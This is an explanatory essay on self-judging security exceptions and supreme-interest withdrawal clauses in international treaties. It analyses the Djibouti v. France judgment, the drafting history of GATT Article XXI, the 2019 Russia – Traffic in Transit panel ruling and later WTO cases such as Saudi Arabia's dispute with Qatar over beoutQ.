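# Self-judging security exceptions and supreme-interest withdrawal clauses in treaties

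## Why treaties contain exceptions and exits, and what "self-judging" means

Many treaties include an escape clause, which lets a party set aside or suspend some of its obligations, or leave the treaty altogether. These clauses are most common where a treaty affects national security, and they appear in agreements on trade, investment, extradition, the sharing of criminal evidence and arms control. Often the state that wants to use the clause also decides whether the conditions for using it exist. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging.

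Treaties contain escape clauses because no government wants to be bound by a promise in an emergency that threatens its survival, and some would refuse to join a treaty that offered no way out. *If the State Considers* (Schill and Briese 2009), a general study of self-judging clauses, describes them as a safety valve that lets states cooperate while protecting the interests they care about most. But if a party can invoke such a clause whenever it likes, the other parties receive very little in return for their own promises. Economists have also modelled this trade-off.

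Judge Hersch Lauterpacht made the strongest form of the objection in 1957, in the Norwegian Loans case before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. France had accepted the Court's jurisdiction except over matters that France itself considered domestic. Lauterpacht wrote that a state which alone decides how far it is bound has "undertaken no obligation". Schill and Briese think the objection is weaker against a treaty clause, because the other parties negotiated and agreed to it, whereas France wrote its exception alone.

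That reply addresses whether the clause is valid, but not whether the promise is still worth anything. On the second question, practice is more reassuring than Lauterpacht's logic. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in one country enforce arbitration awards made in another, but a country may refuse if its own authorities find that enforcement would offend its public policy. Schill and Briese report that refusals are rare and that courts in most states read the exception narrowly, although critics had called it a loophole that could undermine the whole system. The comparison probably makes security clauses look less risky than they are, because the people who decide under the New York Convention are mostly judges handling other people's commercial disputes, rather than ministers who believe their country is under threat.

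### Exception, suspension and withdrawal

Escape clauses differ in how much of the treaty they leave in force. A security exception lets a state depart from particular obligations for security reasons while it remains a party. The best-known one is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). A government that uses it to block certain imports from its trading partners must still meet its other GATT obligations to them.

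Suspending a treaty temporarily halts the parties' obligations to each other but leaves the rest of their legal relationship in place. During the suspension, the general law of treaties forbids the parties to obstruct the treaty's resumption. For example, if two states suspended a limit on weapons tests, testing might be lawful, but it would be hard for either state to defend demolishing the monitoring stations.

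A withdrawal clause lets a state leave a treaty, usually after a notice period, the time between announcing the withdrawal and its taking effect. The standard version in arms control is the supreme-interests clause, which lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is an example. Once the withdrawal takes effect, the state no longer has to perform the treaty, but it may still have some obligations under the default rules described below.

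### Five questions about any escape clause

Two clauses can look alike on the page and work very differently. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. What must have happened? This is the trigger. It may be a specific event, such as a war, or something as loose as "extraordinary events".
2. Who decides that it has happened? It may be the state that wants to escape, a court, or the state on some points and a court on others.
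3. What notice and reasons does the state owe? Under Article X of the NPT a party must give three months' notice and state the events it relies on. The statute of the International Criminal Court is more demanding: a state that withholds evidence on national security grounds must first look for a cooperative solution with the court, and must then give specific reasons if it still refuses.
4. Who may review the claim? A question that a court, tribunal or panel can decide is justiciable. Sometimes the only reviewers are political, such as the UN Security Council or the other parties.
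5. What duties survive? Some obligations may outlast the escape, including responsibility for what the state did beforehand.

The label "self-judging" concerns only the question of who decides, and often only part of that question. A state may have full authority to decide whether an emergency exists and still have to give long notice and detailed reasons and accept continued inspections. Much of the confusion about these clauses comes from assuming that the label also settles the other four questions.

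### How wording moves the decision

A treaty's wording can determine whether a court or a government decides if a security measure is necessary. In 1986 the ICJ ruled on Nicaragua's case against the United States, which turned partly on the two countries' 1956 friendship treaty. The treaty allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The Court held that it could decide for itself whether a measure was necessary. It contrasted the phrase with the GATT's "which it considers necessary", where the words "it considers" give the invoking state a say in that decision.

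Eichberger (2024), in *Self-judgment in international law*, reads the Nicaragua judgment as setting a presumption against treating treaty clauses as self-judging. Under this presumption, a state no longer has the last word just because security is a sensitive subject; the parties must have written that right into the treaty. This was a change from the early twentieth century, when lawyers generally assumed that each state could decide for itself whether a dispute touched its vital interests.

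The ICJ was similarly strict about necessity, the defence in customary law (the unwritten rules that bind states generally) for a state that breaks an obligation in order to avert a grave peril. Hungary invoked it in the 1990s, after abandoning work on a dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia, and argued that the state in peril should decide whether the conditions for the defence were met. The Court answered that such a state is "not the sole judge" of that.

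Some clauses are only partly self-judging, because they leave part of the decision to the state and part to a tribunal. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, a party could take action "that it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only if the action related to arms traffic or nuclear non-proliferation, or was taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. As Schill and Briese read this, the state judged whether the measure was needed, while a tribunal could check objectively whether there was a war or whether the goods were arms. In the NPT, the phrase "if it decides that" applies to the whole condition for withdrawal, so it is harder to identify any part of the decision that is left to anyone else. Schill and Briese suggest that the state may decide whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy, but perhaps not what counts as a supreme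 interest.

The United States and Peru went further in their 2006 trade agreement. They added a footnote to the security exception saying that if a party invokes the exception in arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". In Eichberger's view, some states adopted this stronger wording because courts and tribunals had begun to review clauses that states thought they had reserved to themselves.

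Courts also sometimes give a state leeway when the treaty's wording doesn't require it. The European Convention on Human Rights permits emergency measures only as far as the situation "strictly" requires, which is an objective test. Yet the European Court of Human Rights has long allowed governments a wide margin, reasoning that national authorities are closer to the emergency than an international judge. Schill and Briese call this deference and distinguish it from the discretion that a self-judging clause gives the state. Judges can stop deferring in the next case, but they exceed their powers if they override discretion granted by the treaty, so a government that wants certainty will ask for a self-judging clause.

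### The default rules in the Vienna Convention

Every escape clause is subject to the general law of treaties, most of which is written down in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969. Its basic rule, in Article 26, is that parties must perform every treaty in force in good faith. For an escape clause, good faith means using the right honestly and for its purpose, not as a pretext. Article 31 requires parties to interpret treaties in good faith too.

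Under Part V of the convention (FCDO 1980), a state may leave a treaty only as the treaty or the convention allows. Article 54 permits withdrawal under the treaty's own provisions, or at any time with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 presumes no right to withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In either case, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

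Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, points out that a binding treaty is meant to prevent any party from ending it at its own discretion, yet a state that uses an agreed exit clause is keeping the bargain, because the exit was part of it. McLachlan, in *The assault on international adjudication and the limits of withdrawal*, argues that withdrawal is more than a sovereign prerogative, since it affects the remaining parties and the law places checks on it. These positions are compatible, because a state can have a right to leave and still have obligations to the other parties about how it leaves.

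The convention also provides grounds for termination or suspension that apply whether or not the treaty mentions them. One is material breach, which Article 60 defines as an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured party may terminate or suspend the treaty. In a treaty with more parties, the others may do so only if they all agree. A party acting alone may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator if the breach specially affects it. It may suspend its own obligations more widely only if the treaty is of a kind where one serious breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the obvious candidates, since a state that has given up a weapon is worse off if any rival secretly keeps it.

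Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances, is deliberately narrow. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. A supreme-interests clause has none of these conditions, so a government that can use one has little reason to argue under Article 62.

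A party that relies on one of the convention's own grounds must follow the procedure in Article 65. It must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one within twelve months, either side can start conciliation. The party that gave notice can revoke it at any time before it takes effect.

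It is unclear how firmly the steps in Article 65 of the Vienna Convention bind a state that is not a party to it. Müllerson (2001), in *The ABM Treaty*, recounts a case in which the European Economic Community immediately suspended trade concessions to Yugoslavia because of the fighting there, although their agreement required six months' notice of denunciation. The European Court of Justice upheld the suspension in 1998. The Community was not a party to the convention, and the court held that the Article 65 steps were not part of customary law.

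Under Article 70, a state no longer has to perform a treaty once its withdrawal takes effect, but rights, obligations and legal situations that arose from carrying out the treaty before then remain. A state that broke the treaty in March and left in June is still responsible for the breach. The parties can agree on different consequences, and a carefully drafted withdrawal clause may set them out. Under Article 43, leaving a treaty does not release a state from any duty it also has under other international law.

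### Good faith review: Djibouti v. France

The clearest guide to what a court can still review when the state is the judge is the ICJ's 2008 judgment in *Questions of Mutual Assistance*, usually known as Djibouti v. France. The two countries had signed a convention in 1986 on helping each other with criminal investigations. Under Article 2(c), a state could refuse a request if it "considers" that carrying it out would be likely to prejudice its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. Article 17 required the state to give reasons for any refusal.

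In November 2004 a judge in Djibouti asked France for its file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French official who had died in Djibouti in 1995. The French investigating judge, Sophie Clément, refused in February 2005. She wrote in her decision that the file contained declassified intelligence documents, and that handing it over would compromise France's fundamental interests and the safety of its agents. Djibouti did not receive that explanation. In June the French ambassador wrote only that France was not in a position to comply. France said it had sent an earlier letter citing Article 2(c), but it could not prove this, and the Court disregarded the letter.

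Djibouti did not deny that the clause gave France wide discretion, but argued that even under a self-judging clause a state must act reasonably and in good faith. The ICJ agreed about good faith. It held that France had "a very considerable discretion" but had to use it in good faith, as Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires. The reasons for refusing had to fall within those listed in Article 2, and the person who refused had to have authority to do so under French law.

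France met both requirements. A Paris appeal court had already ruled that the decision belonged to the investigating judge alone, and the ICJ accepted that. Clément's reasons also matched the grounds in Article 2(c). The ICJ noted that her decision did not explain why she could not have sent part of the file with the sensitive pages removed. France explained this only in its pleadings, where it said that the intelligence material ran through the whole file. The Court still let the refusal stand, without asking whether disclosure would have harmed France or weighing the harm against Djibouti's interest in the evidence.

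France lost on the duty to give reasons. Djibouti had seen Clément's decision only in July 2007, when France filed it in the litigation, and the Court held that this was too late. Even the missing letter would not have been enough, because it merely cited the article, and "some brief further explanation was called for". The judges explained that giving reasons allows the refusing state to show its good faith and may help the other state rewrite its request to avoid the problem.

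Djibouti then argued that a state that breaks the duty to give reasons should lose the right to refuse. The Court rejected this too, reasoning that the two articles imposed separate obligations and that the parties would have said so if they had wanted one to depend on the other. According to the press release on the ICJ's 2008 judgment in *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)*, the Court considered its finding of a violation sufficient satisfaction as a remedy and rejected all of Djibouti's other claims.

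Good faith review can therefore expose a state that gives no reason, or a reason unrelated to the clause, but it will rarely expose one that exaggerates a danger of the kind the clause covers. Schill and Briese conclude that a self-judging clause normally leaves a court's jurisdiction intact but makes its review less intense. They suggest that international judges draw on the approach of national courts, which mainly check officials' discretionary decisions for procedural faults and abuse and do not reassess the merits.

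All of this assumes a court with jurisdiction. The ICJ could hear Djibouti's claim only because France agreed to the case after Djibouti had filed it. Müllerson notes that the arms control treaties between the superpowers do not provide for an impartial third party to settle disputes. A state that withdraws from one of these treaties must still act in good faith toward its partners, but the partners have to judge for themselves whether it did.

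## The GATT security exception and the Russia – Traffic in Transit ruling of 2019

Unlike the superpowers' arms control treaties, world trade law provides a tribunal that an injured state can turn to without the other side's agreement. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that believes another member has broken the rules can demand a panel, the three-person body that decides a dispute at first instance. Governments wrote the GATT's security exception in 1947, but nobody ruled on how much of it the invoking state may judge for itself until April 2019, when a panel did so in a case that Ukraine had brought against Russia. The panel's report, the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), also contains a detailed history of the clause.

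### The wording of Article XXI(b)

Article XXI(b) allows a state to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action meets one of three descriptions:

- (i) it relates to fissionable materials or the materials they come from;
- (ii) it relates to traffic in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment;
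- (iii) the state takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The difficulty lies in the words "which it considers", because the grammar leaves open how far they reach. The panel set out three possible readings in paragraph 7.63 of its report:

1. The words cover only "necessary". The state decides whether its action is needed, and a tribunal may review everything else.
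2. They also cover "its essential security interests", so the state decides what those interests are as well.
3. They cover the three listed circumstances too, so the state decides even whether there is a war or an emergency.

Only the third reading makes the clause wholly self-judging.

### Too tight or too broad: the drafting of 1946–47

The GATT grew out of a larger American plan for an International Trade Organization, which was never established. Negotiators drafted the organization's charter and the GATT at the same time, and used almost the same wording for the security exception in both.

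The February 1947 draft charter listed security measures among the general exceptions, alongside measures protecting public morals and health. None of the security items contained the words "it considers", and a ban on disguised trade restrictions applied to the whole list. In May the United States proposed moving the security items to the end of the charter, where they would apply to the whole charter.

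The American delegates then argued among themselves about how much freedom to claim. The WTO panel relied on the legal historian Kenneth Vandevelde's study of the delegation's papers for its account of this debate. Some delegates wanted to protect any action that a member "may consider to be necessary and to relate to" the listed subjects, which would have let the member judge both whether its action was necessary and whether it related to those subjects. The War Department's representative wanted to go further and let each member interpret the exception itself, outside the charter's dispute procedure. Their opponents feared that other countries would abuse such a clause. One said it would be "far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to include it. The opponents won the vote, and the American proposal of 4 July 1947 let each member judge only whether its action was necessary.

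The other governments discussed the text in Geneva on 24 July. The Dutch delegate worried about "a very big loophole" that might, for example, let the Netherlands claim an emergency because several peace treaties were still unsigned, and then protect its farmers regardless of the charter. The American delegate agreed that an exception for anything relating to a member's security "would permit anything under the sun". The delegate said the drafters could not make the clause so tight that it prohibited real security measures, or so broad that countries could use it for commercial ones. The emergency they mainly had in mind was a situation like that of 1939 to 1941, when the United States was not yet at war but had already put its imports and exports under rigid control.

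Australia asked whether moving the exception to the end of the charter would exempt it from the rules on consultation and disputes. The American delegate said it would not, and Australia dropped its reservation. The 2019 panel treated this exchange as support for its power to review, but the answer was more ambiguous. The delegate also said that nobody could claim that a member acting under the exception was violating the charter, although a member harmed by the action could seek redress "of some kind". That could mean either that a tribunal may decide whether the exception applies, or that the injured state may ask for compensation but may not question the invocation. Later that month a subcommittee deleted a clause that would have let members refer security questions to the ICJ, a deletion the panel mentioned only in a footnote.

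The drafting record is therefore good evidence that the American delegation considered and rejected a wholly self-judging clause. It is weaker evidence of what the other governments thought they were signing, since they had not seen the delegation's internal debate.

### Seventy years without a ruling

Governments relied on the exception many times before 2019 without getting a ruling on what it meant, partly for procedural reasons. Until 1989 the GATT's members set up panels, fixed their terms of reference and adopted their reports by consensus, so the accused state could block or narrow a case at each stage.

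Czechoslovakia brought the first complaint. From 1948 the United States licensed scarce or militarily useful goods for export to the western European countries in the Marshall Plan, but restricted their export to eastern Europe to keep out anything that would add to the region's "military potential". According to the WTO's *Article XXI*, a database entry on the dispute, Czechoslovakia approached the United States in December 1948 and received no reply. It argued before the GATT's members that supplying a military establishment is much narrower than adding to military potential, which almost any product might do. The United States refused to name the goods it thought most strategic. Britain said that "every country must be the judge in the last resort" of its own security, but urged caution. Cuba thought the complaint had no factual basis. Members rejected the complaint in 1949 by 17 votes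 to 1, with 3 abstentions.

Two years later the United States admitted that it was in the wrong over its restrictions on dairy imports. Congress had imposed them through a statute that called them necessary for the country's essential security interests in "the existing emergency in international relations", which is almost the GATT's own phrase. The executive branch did not defend the restrictions, and the Under Secretary of Agriculture warned senators that other countries would use the same excuse to keep out American farm products. American officials had more to lose from such imitation than to gain from protecting cheese. After the Netherlands and Denmark complained, the GATT's members allowed the Netherlands to cap its imports of American wheat flour and renewed the permission every year until 1959, without any tribunal having to interpret Article XXI.

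Ghana invoked the exception in 1961 to justify a ban on imports from Portugal, which was then applying to join the GATT. The 2019 panel gave Ghana's claim no weight, because the two countries did not yet have obligations to each other under the agreement. Canada later cited the claim as an example of a government interpreting national security broadly.

Sweden's case is probably the most notorious. In 1975 it announced a global quota on imports of leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots. Its shoe industry had been shrinking since the 1960s, and the government argued that the country needed a minimum of domestic production to meet basic needs in a war. Sweden cautiously claimed to be acting in "the spirit of Article XXI". Other members doubted that the GATT allowed the quota and complained that Sweden had given no detailed economic justification. Sweden offered to consult them and ended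 the quotas on leather and plastic shoes in July 1977.

The dispute over the Falklands War of 1982 was different because nobody suspected the sanctioning governments of protecting an industry. The European Communities, Canada and Australia suspended imports from Argentina after its conflict with Britain began. They said they were exercising inherent rights that Article XXI merely reflected, and the Communities added that such measures needed no notification, justification or approval. Argentina replied that the UN Security Council had not authorized sanctions. Spain thought Britain could rely on the emergency but doubted that countries outside the conflict could.

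Argentina asked for a formal interpretation of the clause. Members instead adopted a procedural decision in November 1982. Under it, members should inform each other "to the fullest extent possible" of measures they take under Article XXI, and a state affected by such measures keeps its full rights under the GATT. Members did not settle who judges an emergency.

The question came up again in May 1985, when the United States banned all trade with Nicaragua. Nicaragua said it was absurd to think a country of its size could threaten American security, and argued that there had to be "some correspondence" between a measure and the situation that prompted it. India also wanted a genuine link between the security interest and the trade measure. The United States answered that each member judges for itself what its security requires. It accepted a panel only on condition that the panel would not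 examine whether its use of the security exception was valid or what had motivated it. The panel concluded that it could not find the United States either in breach of its obligations or in compliance with them. Nicaragua refused to let the members adopt such a report, and the embargo lasted until 1990.

The ICJ dealt with the same embargo in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, under a friendship treaty that lacked the words "which it considers" and so left the Court free to review whether the embargo was necessary. Nicaragua later told the GATT's members that the Court had found the embargo unnecessary for any American security interest. Within a few months of the judgment, the GATT panel declared itself unable to rule on the embargo, partly because the GATT was worded differently and partly because the United States had negotiated limits on what the panel could examine.

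Both Russia and Ukraine cited the Nicaragua judgment in 2019, but the WTO panel did not rely on it. The panel reasoned that the ICJ had used the GATT clause only as a contrast and had not interpreted it. That seems correct. The judgment establishes that adding "which it considers" gives the state more discretion, but it does not settle whether that discretion extends to the existence of an emergency.

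Politicians nevertheless took the lack of rulings as permission. US Senator D'Amato (1995) told the Senate that Article XXI was broad enough to cover a bill on secondary sanctions, which would penalize outsiders for dealing with Iran. He cited the American measures against Cuba, Nicaragua and Czechoslovakia as precedents. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article, reviews the disputes of 1949, 1961, 1975 and 1982 and argues that they do not support a wholly self-judging reading.

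The 2019 panel found that the members had no common understanding of whether the security exception was self-judging. Their views tended to change with their interests. In 1985, Nicaragua insisted on a link between a security measure and a threat. In 1999, it taxed goods from Colombia and Honduras over a maritime boundary dispute, then argued that the state applying such a measure should be "the sole judge" of its essential security interests. By then a complaining state could no longer be refused a panel, and Colombia obtained one in 2000, but nobody appointed the panelists.

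### Russia's transit bans and the two arguments against review

The Russian case grew out of the change of government in Ukraine in February 2014. The new government chose economic integration with the European Union over the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs bloc that includes Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Relations with Russia collapsed, and several countries imposed sanctions on Russia. In August 2014 Russia responded by banning a list of food and farm products from those countries. It then restricted the transit of Ukrainian cargo across its territory in three stages:

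- In November 2014 it stopped goods on the banned list that were subject to animal or plant health checks from passing from Ukraine through Belarus and on across Russia.
- On 1 January 2016 it required road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan to enter Russia only from Belarus, with special seals and registration cards. It later applied the same rule to cargo for Kyrgyzstan.
- On 1 July 2016 it banned transit to those two countries altogether for goods on the banned list and for goods that would owe import duty under the bloc's tariff. Russia could grant exceptions if the destination government asked.

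Ukraine complained to the WTO in September 2016. It mainly claimed that the measures broke Article V of the GATT, which requires members to let each other's goods cross their territory by the most convenient routes, without distinctions based on the goods' origin or destination. It also claimed that Russia had failed to publish and administer the rules properly, and had broken commitments it made when it joined the WTO.

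Russia offered no defence on any of these points. It argued that an emergency had arisen in 2014 and that Article XXI gave it sole discretion to decide whether there was an emergency, what its essential interests were and what they required. Russia concluded that the panel lacked jurisdiction and should only record that it had invoked the clause. It also warned that the WTO was not equipped to handle wars and would damage the trading system if it tried.

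The United States took part as a third party because, although it had no stake in the transit dispute, it had a large one in whether panels could review security claims. It first argued that the panel had no authority to review Russia's invocation of the security exception. It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction over the dispute but argued that the dispute was not justiciable, because no legal criteria exist for judging what a state considers essential to its security. In practice, this would have had the same result as Russia's argument. Most other third parties that took a position, including Australia, Brazil and the European Union, accepted some review. Singapore took a middle position. It considered the existence of an emergency "inherently subjective" but would have let a panel check that a state had acted in good faith.

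### Why Russia lost on jurisdiction

The panel began with the principle that a tribunal can decide whether it has jurisdiction (paragraph 7.53). The WTO's dispute rules do not treat Article XXI differently from other articles. Russia's objection therefore depended entirely on the meaning of the clause, so the panel had to interpret the clause to answer the objection.

The panel first tested the widest reading, under which the clause is wholly self-judging, and conceded in paragraph 7.65 that the grammar could support it. However, the three listed circumstances are there to limit the state's discretion, and logically they would limit it very little if the state alone decided whether they existed. The panel also thought that the circumstances were facts outsiders could establish, such as whether a war is going on and whether a government acted during it. Finally, it considered the GATT's purpose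 of making trade secure and predictable. A wholly self-judging clause would turn each member's obligations into a "potestative condition", meaning a promise that binds only as long as the person who made it wishes (paragraph 7.79). Lauterpacht had objected to France's reservation in 1957 on much the same ground.

The panel concluded in paragraph 7.82 that "which it considers" does not extend to the circumstances in subparagraph (iii), so a tribunal must determine objectively whether there was a war or an emergency. It considered that the drafting history confirmed this reading. Invoking Article XXI, it said, was not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny" (paragraph 7.100). It therefore rejected both Russia's plea and the American argument. In a footnote, the panel added that the ICJ has long held that a political background alone is no reason to decline a legal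 question.

### Why Russia won the case

#### Was there an emergency?

The panel, having claimed the right to decide whether an emergency in international relations existed, defined one as a situation of armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state" (paragraph 7.76). Political or economic disputes, however serious, do not qualify unless they give rise to interests of defence or of law and public order (paragraph 7.75). The second half of the definition is rather loose, since "heightened tension" could describe many relationships between rivals. It is limited mainly by the requirement that defence or public order be at stake.

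Russia was reluctant to say what the emergency was. At the second hearing it posed a "hypothetical question" about a country whose neighbour has unrest near their border and loses control of that border, while refugees cross over and other states impose sanctions. The panel asked how closely this matched reality. Russia's representative said Russia could not disclose some information, and pointed to a report in which Ukraine had described the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. Ukraine protested that it was still "in the dark" about which emergency Russia meant, but the panel thought the situation was clear enough (paragraph 7.119).

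The panel then found that the emergency had existed since 2014. It cited a UN General Assembly resolution of March 2014 on Ukraine's territorial integrity, a December 2016 resolution in which the Assembly recognized that the situation involved armed conflict, and other countries' sanctions on Russia (paragraph 7.122). All three transit measures dated from this period, so Russia had taken them "in time of" the emergency.

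Russia had voted against both resolutions, and the second condemned its occupation of Crimea. It won this step because other governments had condemned it. The panel held in paragraph 7.121 that it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency, which leaves a gap in the test. Under the Vienna Convention's rule on a fundamental change of circumstances, a state cannot rely on a change that it caused by its own breach, but under the panel's reading of Article XXI, a state that starts a war may restrict trade because of that war. The panel had practical reasons to avoid the question of responsibility, since a trade tribunal would otherwise have to assign blame for wars.

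#### Which interests did Russia want to protect?

A state has much more freedom in identifying its essential security interests. The panel defined these as interests relating to "the quintessential functions of the state", namely protecting its territory and people from external threats and keeping order at home (paragraph 7.130). The particular interests depend on a state's situation and perceptions, so each state generally decides for itself what they are. It must do so in good faith, which means it may not relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest to escape its obligations (paragraph 7.133). It must also describe the interest well enough to show that it is genuine.

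Under paragraph 7.135 of the panel report, the further an emergency is from armed conflict or a breakdown of order, the more precisely the state invoking the exception must explain which security interests are at stake. If shells are falling near its border, those interests are obvious, but if it is merely on bad terms with another government, it has to spell them out.

The panel placed the events of 2014 very close to the "hard core" of war. Russia had never stated its interests outright, but the panel found its allusions to the security of the border "minimally satisfactory" in the circumstances (paragraph 7.137). The panel was more lenient than the ICJ had been with France in the Djibouti case, where a bare reference to the relevant article did not count as giving reasons. The convention in that case contained a separate duty to explain a refusal, while Article XXI has none. The panel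 also did not penalize Russia for ignoring the 1982 decision on informing other members, although Ukraine pointed out that Russia had not notified any of the measures.

#### Could the measures plausibly protect them?

Good faith also applies to the link between the interests and the measures. The panel asked only that measures meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" (paragraph 7.138). A measure fails if it is so remote from, or unrelated to, the emergency that the state could not plausibly have adopted it to protect the interests arising from that emergency.

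Ukraine argued that the 2016 measures were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union, and the evidence was strong. The first measure took effect on 1 January 2016, the day the agreement provisionally came into force. The goods that Russia banned in July included those subject to import duty, a criterion that suggests a customs purpose more than a military one. The panel accepted that the measures were an immediate response to the agreement but called this "only a partial explanation" (paragraph 7.141). Ukraine's turn towards the European Union, the collapse of its relations with Russia and the sanctions all belonged to the same chain of events, so a response to one was also related to the others. The 2014 measure stopped traders from evading Russia's import bans, which were themselves a response to the sanctions. All the measures also restricted traffic from a country with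 which Russia had an insecure border. The panel found the link plausible, even though some trade still crossed that border.

Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the political from the economic*, tried to separate the security interests that Russia invoked from the economic considerations behind the transit measures. The panel's test does not require this, because a measure with both motives passes as long as the security motive is believable, even if the commercial motive was stronger.

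#### Were they necessary?

The panel left it entirely to Russia to decide whether the measures were necessary (paragraph 7.146). If the words "which it considers" are to have any effect, a tribunal must at least be barred from asking whether a milder measure would have worked. The panel therefore found that Article XXI covered all the transit measures, and it recommended no remedy. It added that if Russia had taken the measures in normal times, Ukraine would have made a prima facie case that they broke the rules on freedom of transit.

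The same interpretation led Russia to lose on jurisdiction and win on the merits. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed, which was an easy question in this case. It left itself little or no power to review the issues on which Ukraine had its best arguments, which were Russia's motives and whether such sweeping bans were needed. Neither side appealed, and the WTO's members adopted the report on 26 April 2019.

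### Does the reasoning hold up?

The panel's concession about grammar supports reading the clause as wholly self-judging. Article XXI(b) is a single sentence, and "which it considers" comes before everything that the panel reserved for itself. The three circumstances would also still serve a purpose if the state judged them. A government would have to consider honestly whether there was an emergency or else claim publicly, and falsely, that it had done so. A tribunal could still check for good faith, as the ICJ did with France. The panel therefore somewhat overstated its argument that the list would otherwise have no purpose.

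Other parts of the text favour the panel. In the third circumstance the state must take its action "in time of" an emergency, which describes when something happened rather than what a government believed. The wording also varies within Article XXI. Paragraph (a) lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and no list of circumstances follows. Paragraph (c), on action under the UN Charter, does not contain "it considers". Paragraph (b) combines the phrase with a list, which suggests that the state judges what is necessary and a panel judges whether a listed circumstance exists. The rejected American wording of July 1947 supports the same reading, since delegates who wanted the member to judge the listed subjects thought they needed extra words to achieve it. The panel's reading is the better one, though another tribunal could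 have reached the other without distorting the text.

Another objection to the plausibility step is that it is circular. The state names its own interests, and its measure need only be a plausible way of protecting them, so a government that wants to keep a measure can describe its interests to fit. In this case the panel had to infer Russia's interests from the emergency and then asked whether the measures were too remote from that same emergency, so finding that an emergency existed nearly settled the other steps.

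The exception is not entirely circular, however, because a state cannot create an emergency by declaring one. Sweden in 1975 would have failed at the first step under subparagraph (iii) because it was at peace and its shoemakers' troubles were economic. A real emergency does not excuse every measure either. If a country at war with its neighbour blocked footwear from a distant ally, it would have to explain how the ban protected its security. In 2020 another WTO panel rejected part of Saudi Arabia's defence because it failed this plausibility test. The test is weakest when a state has both a genuine conflict and a commercial grievance with the same country, as in the Russian case. Under a stricter test, a panel would have to weigh the state's motives or look for milder alternatives, and the word "considers" rules out the second.

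The United States criticized the ruling from the opposite side, calling it "seriously flawed". *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note in the *American Journal of International Law* (2020), reports that one US complaint was that Russia had presented no arguments on the exception and the panel had improperly made them on its behalf. The complaint has some merit. The panel assembled the case for an emergency from a hypothetical question and a reference to Ukraine's own report, and it also identified the security interests on Russia's behalf. But it would have been strange for the panel to ignore a war that the General Assembly had recognized, and the sliding scale in paragraph 7.135 at least explains why the next state to invoke the exception might have to say more.

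The panel also conducted its analysis in an unusual order. WTO panels normally establish that a measure breaks a rule before they consider exceptions, but this one considered the exception first and examined the breach only in case of an appeal. It reasoned that it did not need to know how far Russia had departed from the rules, because it would not be reviewing necessity (paragraph 7.108). The *American Journal* case note suggests that the WTO's Appellate Body might have objected if anyone had appealed. The note is favourable on the substance, arguing that the panel closed a major loophole while showing considerable deference to Russia's sovereignty.

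The same note predicts more trouble from subparagraph (ii), which covers goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. Armies need many kinds of goods, and a government invoking the provision does not have to show an emergency. Czechoslovakia had complained about this kind of breadth in 1949. In 1970, Austria even used the provision to defend restrictions on imported penicillin, saying that it needed a local source in case of emergency. Other members replied that they managed without such restrictions, but Austria kept some of them until 1990.

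## How the ruling has fared at the WTO since 2019

WTO panels applied the security exception in six more reports in 2020 and 2022. In each, the panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, as the 2019 panel had done, and the state invoking the exception lost at least part of its case. None of these reports has taken legal effect.

### Saudi Arabia and the pirated football

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia and several other governments cut diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which they accused of supporting terrorism. Qatar denied it. Two months later a pirate service called beoutQ began rebroadcasting sports programmes for which the Qatari company beIN held exclusive regional rights. Stewart (2020) summarized the dispute in *Qatar's WTO dispute with Saudi Arabia* when the ruling came out.

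Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), whose security exception uses almost the same words as the GATT's. Its main grievances were that official measures against showing sympathy for Qatar had prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, and that the Saudi authorities had not prosecuted beoutQ. Saudi municipalities had even advertised public screenings of the 2018 World Cup, in some cases with images of beoutQ's pirated broadcasts.

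The panel followed the steps of the 2019 test. It found an emergency mainly because Saudi Arabia had severed all relations with Qatar, which states rarely do short of war, and it took no position on whether the accusations of terrorism were true. Qatar and Japan warned that this reasoning could become circular, since a government might cut ties, call the rupture an emergency and then use that emergency to justify the rupture. The panel did not have to address this concern because Qatar had not challenged the rupture itself. The test still has a weakness, however, because a state can help to create an emergency by acting drastically enough.

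At the plausibility step, the panel accepted Saudi Arabia's defence for one measure and rejected it for the other. Saudi Arabia said it was protecting itself from terrorism and extremism, partly by ending all contact between its people and Qataris. Keeping Saudi lawyers away from a Qatari client fitted that policy, so the exception covered it. Prosecuting beoutQ would not have required any Saudi official to deal with a Qatari. The piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries, and Brazil told the panel that it could not see how tolerating the piracy protected anyone's security. The panel found no connection between the failure to prosecute and the emergency.

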